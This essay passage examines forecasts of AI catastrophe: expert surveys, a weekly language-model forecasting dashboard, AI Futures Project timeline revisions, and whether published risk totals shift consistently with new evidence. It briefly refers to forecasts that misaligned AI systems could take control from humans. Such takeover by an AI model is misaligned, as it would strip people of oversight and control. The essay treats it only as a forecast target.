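There may be reasons for such a cut. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count for that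 question because the models had already been released, but an expert could reasonably treat it as a sign that governments will step in. If the estimate is still 2% next year, it will look like habit unless the experts give a reason of this kind in their explanations.

### Twenty-four hazards and no total

The 2025 survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, by contrast, has a long list of components but no headline estimate. The components also overlap. MIT's summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists "False or misleading information", "loss of consensus reality" and large-scale disinformation as three separate risks, and counts the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophic outcome. A single collapse could therefore appear under all three risks.

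The experts also estimated each risk assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues report that the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 then falls from 18 to five, though all 24 remain above 5%. The table shows what the chance of at least one catastrophe could be if every risk above 10% were exactly 10% and all the others were 5%.

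| | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Risks at 10% | 18 | 5 |
| Total if the risks overlap completely | 10% | 10% |
| Total if they are independent | 89% | 78% |
| Total if they overlap as little as possible | 100% | 100% |

(The 85% near the start counted only the 18 larger risks.)

Halving thirteen components lowers the total by at most 11 points in these three cases. If the risks overlap completely, the total doesn't change, because any one of the five components still at 10% is enough to keep it at 10%. A long list of hazards can therefore produce a steady total without offsetting revisions or anchoring. But nobody asked these experts for a total, so their answers can't show whether they would have kept one fixed.

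LEAP's question about a smaller AI-driven event by 2050 is closer to a total. The median expert gave it a 62% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if such an event happens, the experts see a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

Both studies set a financial threshold of $100 billion, but LEAP's threshold for deaths was 50 and the MIT study's was a million. LEAP's event should therefore be more likely, yet its estimate of 16% is lower than the 21.5% that the MIT panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone, over a period that ends at about the same time.

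Part of the difference must come from intangible harms such as the loss of privacy, which only the MIT study counted. The word "event" may matter even more. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. Over five years, such losses add up to more than $100 billion. An expert who adds up AI's share of them could count a catastrophe that an expert looking for a single event would not. The two panels also contain different people, who may really disagree.

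### Forecasts by language models

Language models can answer the same questions far more often than people can. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the dashboard that supplied the model forecasts given earlier. The dashboard runs every week, and each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. When a forecast stays the same, readers can check whether the reasons given for it have changed.

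Four models contributed to the first published forecasts, in September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

The dashboard also links the total to one possible component, the capability of the best AI model, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The forecasting models predicted that the top score would reach 176 by March 2027. Each model also gave a forecast based on a higher score, which it had estimated had only a 25% chance of being exceeded. In that case, its probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was higher. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that the group's probability rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

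If higher scores increase the risk, lower scores have to reduce it. In a simplified case with two equally likely results, one of which multiplies the forecast by 1.42, the other would have to multiply it by 0.58, giving about 0.27%, so that the two average to the present 0.47%.

This makes the dashboard a useful test. Suppose that in March 2027 the top score is as high as the models assumed, but the forecast is still 0.47%. The passage of six months couldn't explain this, because the models put the risk over the first twelve months at only 0.01%. Either other news lowered the risk or the models were wrong about how they would respond to a higher score. Their written explanations should help show which.

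A change in the group of models could also hide the effect. The dashboard uses the highest-scoring models, at most one from each family, so new releases replace older ones. Suppose four models forecast 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, for a median of 6%. If a new model at 7% replaces the lowest one, the median rises to 6.75%, although the other three forecasts are unchanged. A replacement with a lower forecast could cancel a real increase. Researchers would need to follow each model separately and keep running retired models for a while alongside their successors.

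Language models could anchor on old estimates even though they have no reputation to protect. A model that searches the web for evidence about AI catastrophe will find many published estimates, perhaps including the dashboard's own.

### When the dates move and the risk is a word

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, revises its dates often and explains why. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, expected AI to automate coding later than he had predicted. But by the spring, he had moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) again moved the group's forecasts slightly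 earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The largest change came in November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

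They concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

His two estimates of the risk are close, although his expected dates moved both later and earlier in the years between them. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 65%. Some years later, in July 2026, he gave a podcast a figure of 70%. Many people took this to mean extinction, but Hamamoto, a columnist who analysed the interview, explains that it was the probability of a huge catastrophe in which AI systems take control. The two estimates are therefore not for identical events.

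The July figure predates the November update, and Kokotajlo later described his view in words in an interview on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years, but that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, people would "probably" lose control to misaligned AI in that time.

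"Probably" fits a total of 70%, but also 55% or 85%. The statement also assumes that companies don't slow down, and it has a much shorter deadline than 2070. So it doesn't show whether the November evidence changed his total.

A forecaster in his position could change his risk estimate only slightly and remain consistent. Suppose the forecaster gives superhuman AI researchers a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% if they do and 60% if they don't. The total is 70%. Raising the chance of early arrival to 85% lifts the total to only 77%, because the forecaster thinks the risk is high either way. For someone who is nearly sure that the technology will come before the deadline, better evidence that it is coming soon matters mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues think this lost time matters, since they write that companies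 aren't on track to make such a system safe. It would help if people who revise their dates every quarter revised a dated risk estimate for a fixed event at the same time.

Some people's totals change over time. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in August 2026, the blogger Robins (2026) tried to explain why the estimate had risen from 3.38% in just over a year. Nobody knows this probability to two decimal places, but the figures let a reader calculate how strong the new evidence had to be. The odds rose from about 1 to 29 to about 1 to 5, so if the old estimate was sound, the new evidence must have been about six times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. By the rule that Carlsmith applied to his own revision, Robins should have thought in 2025 that there was at most a 19% chance of ever reaching an estimate as high as 17.42%.
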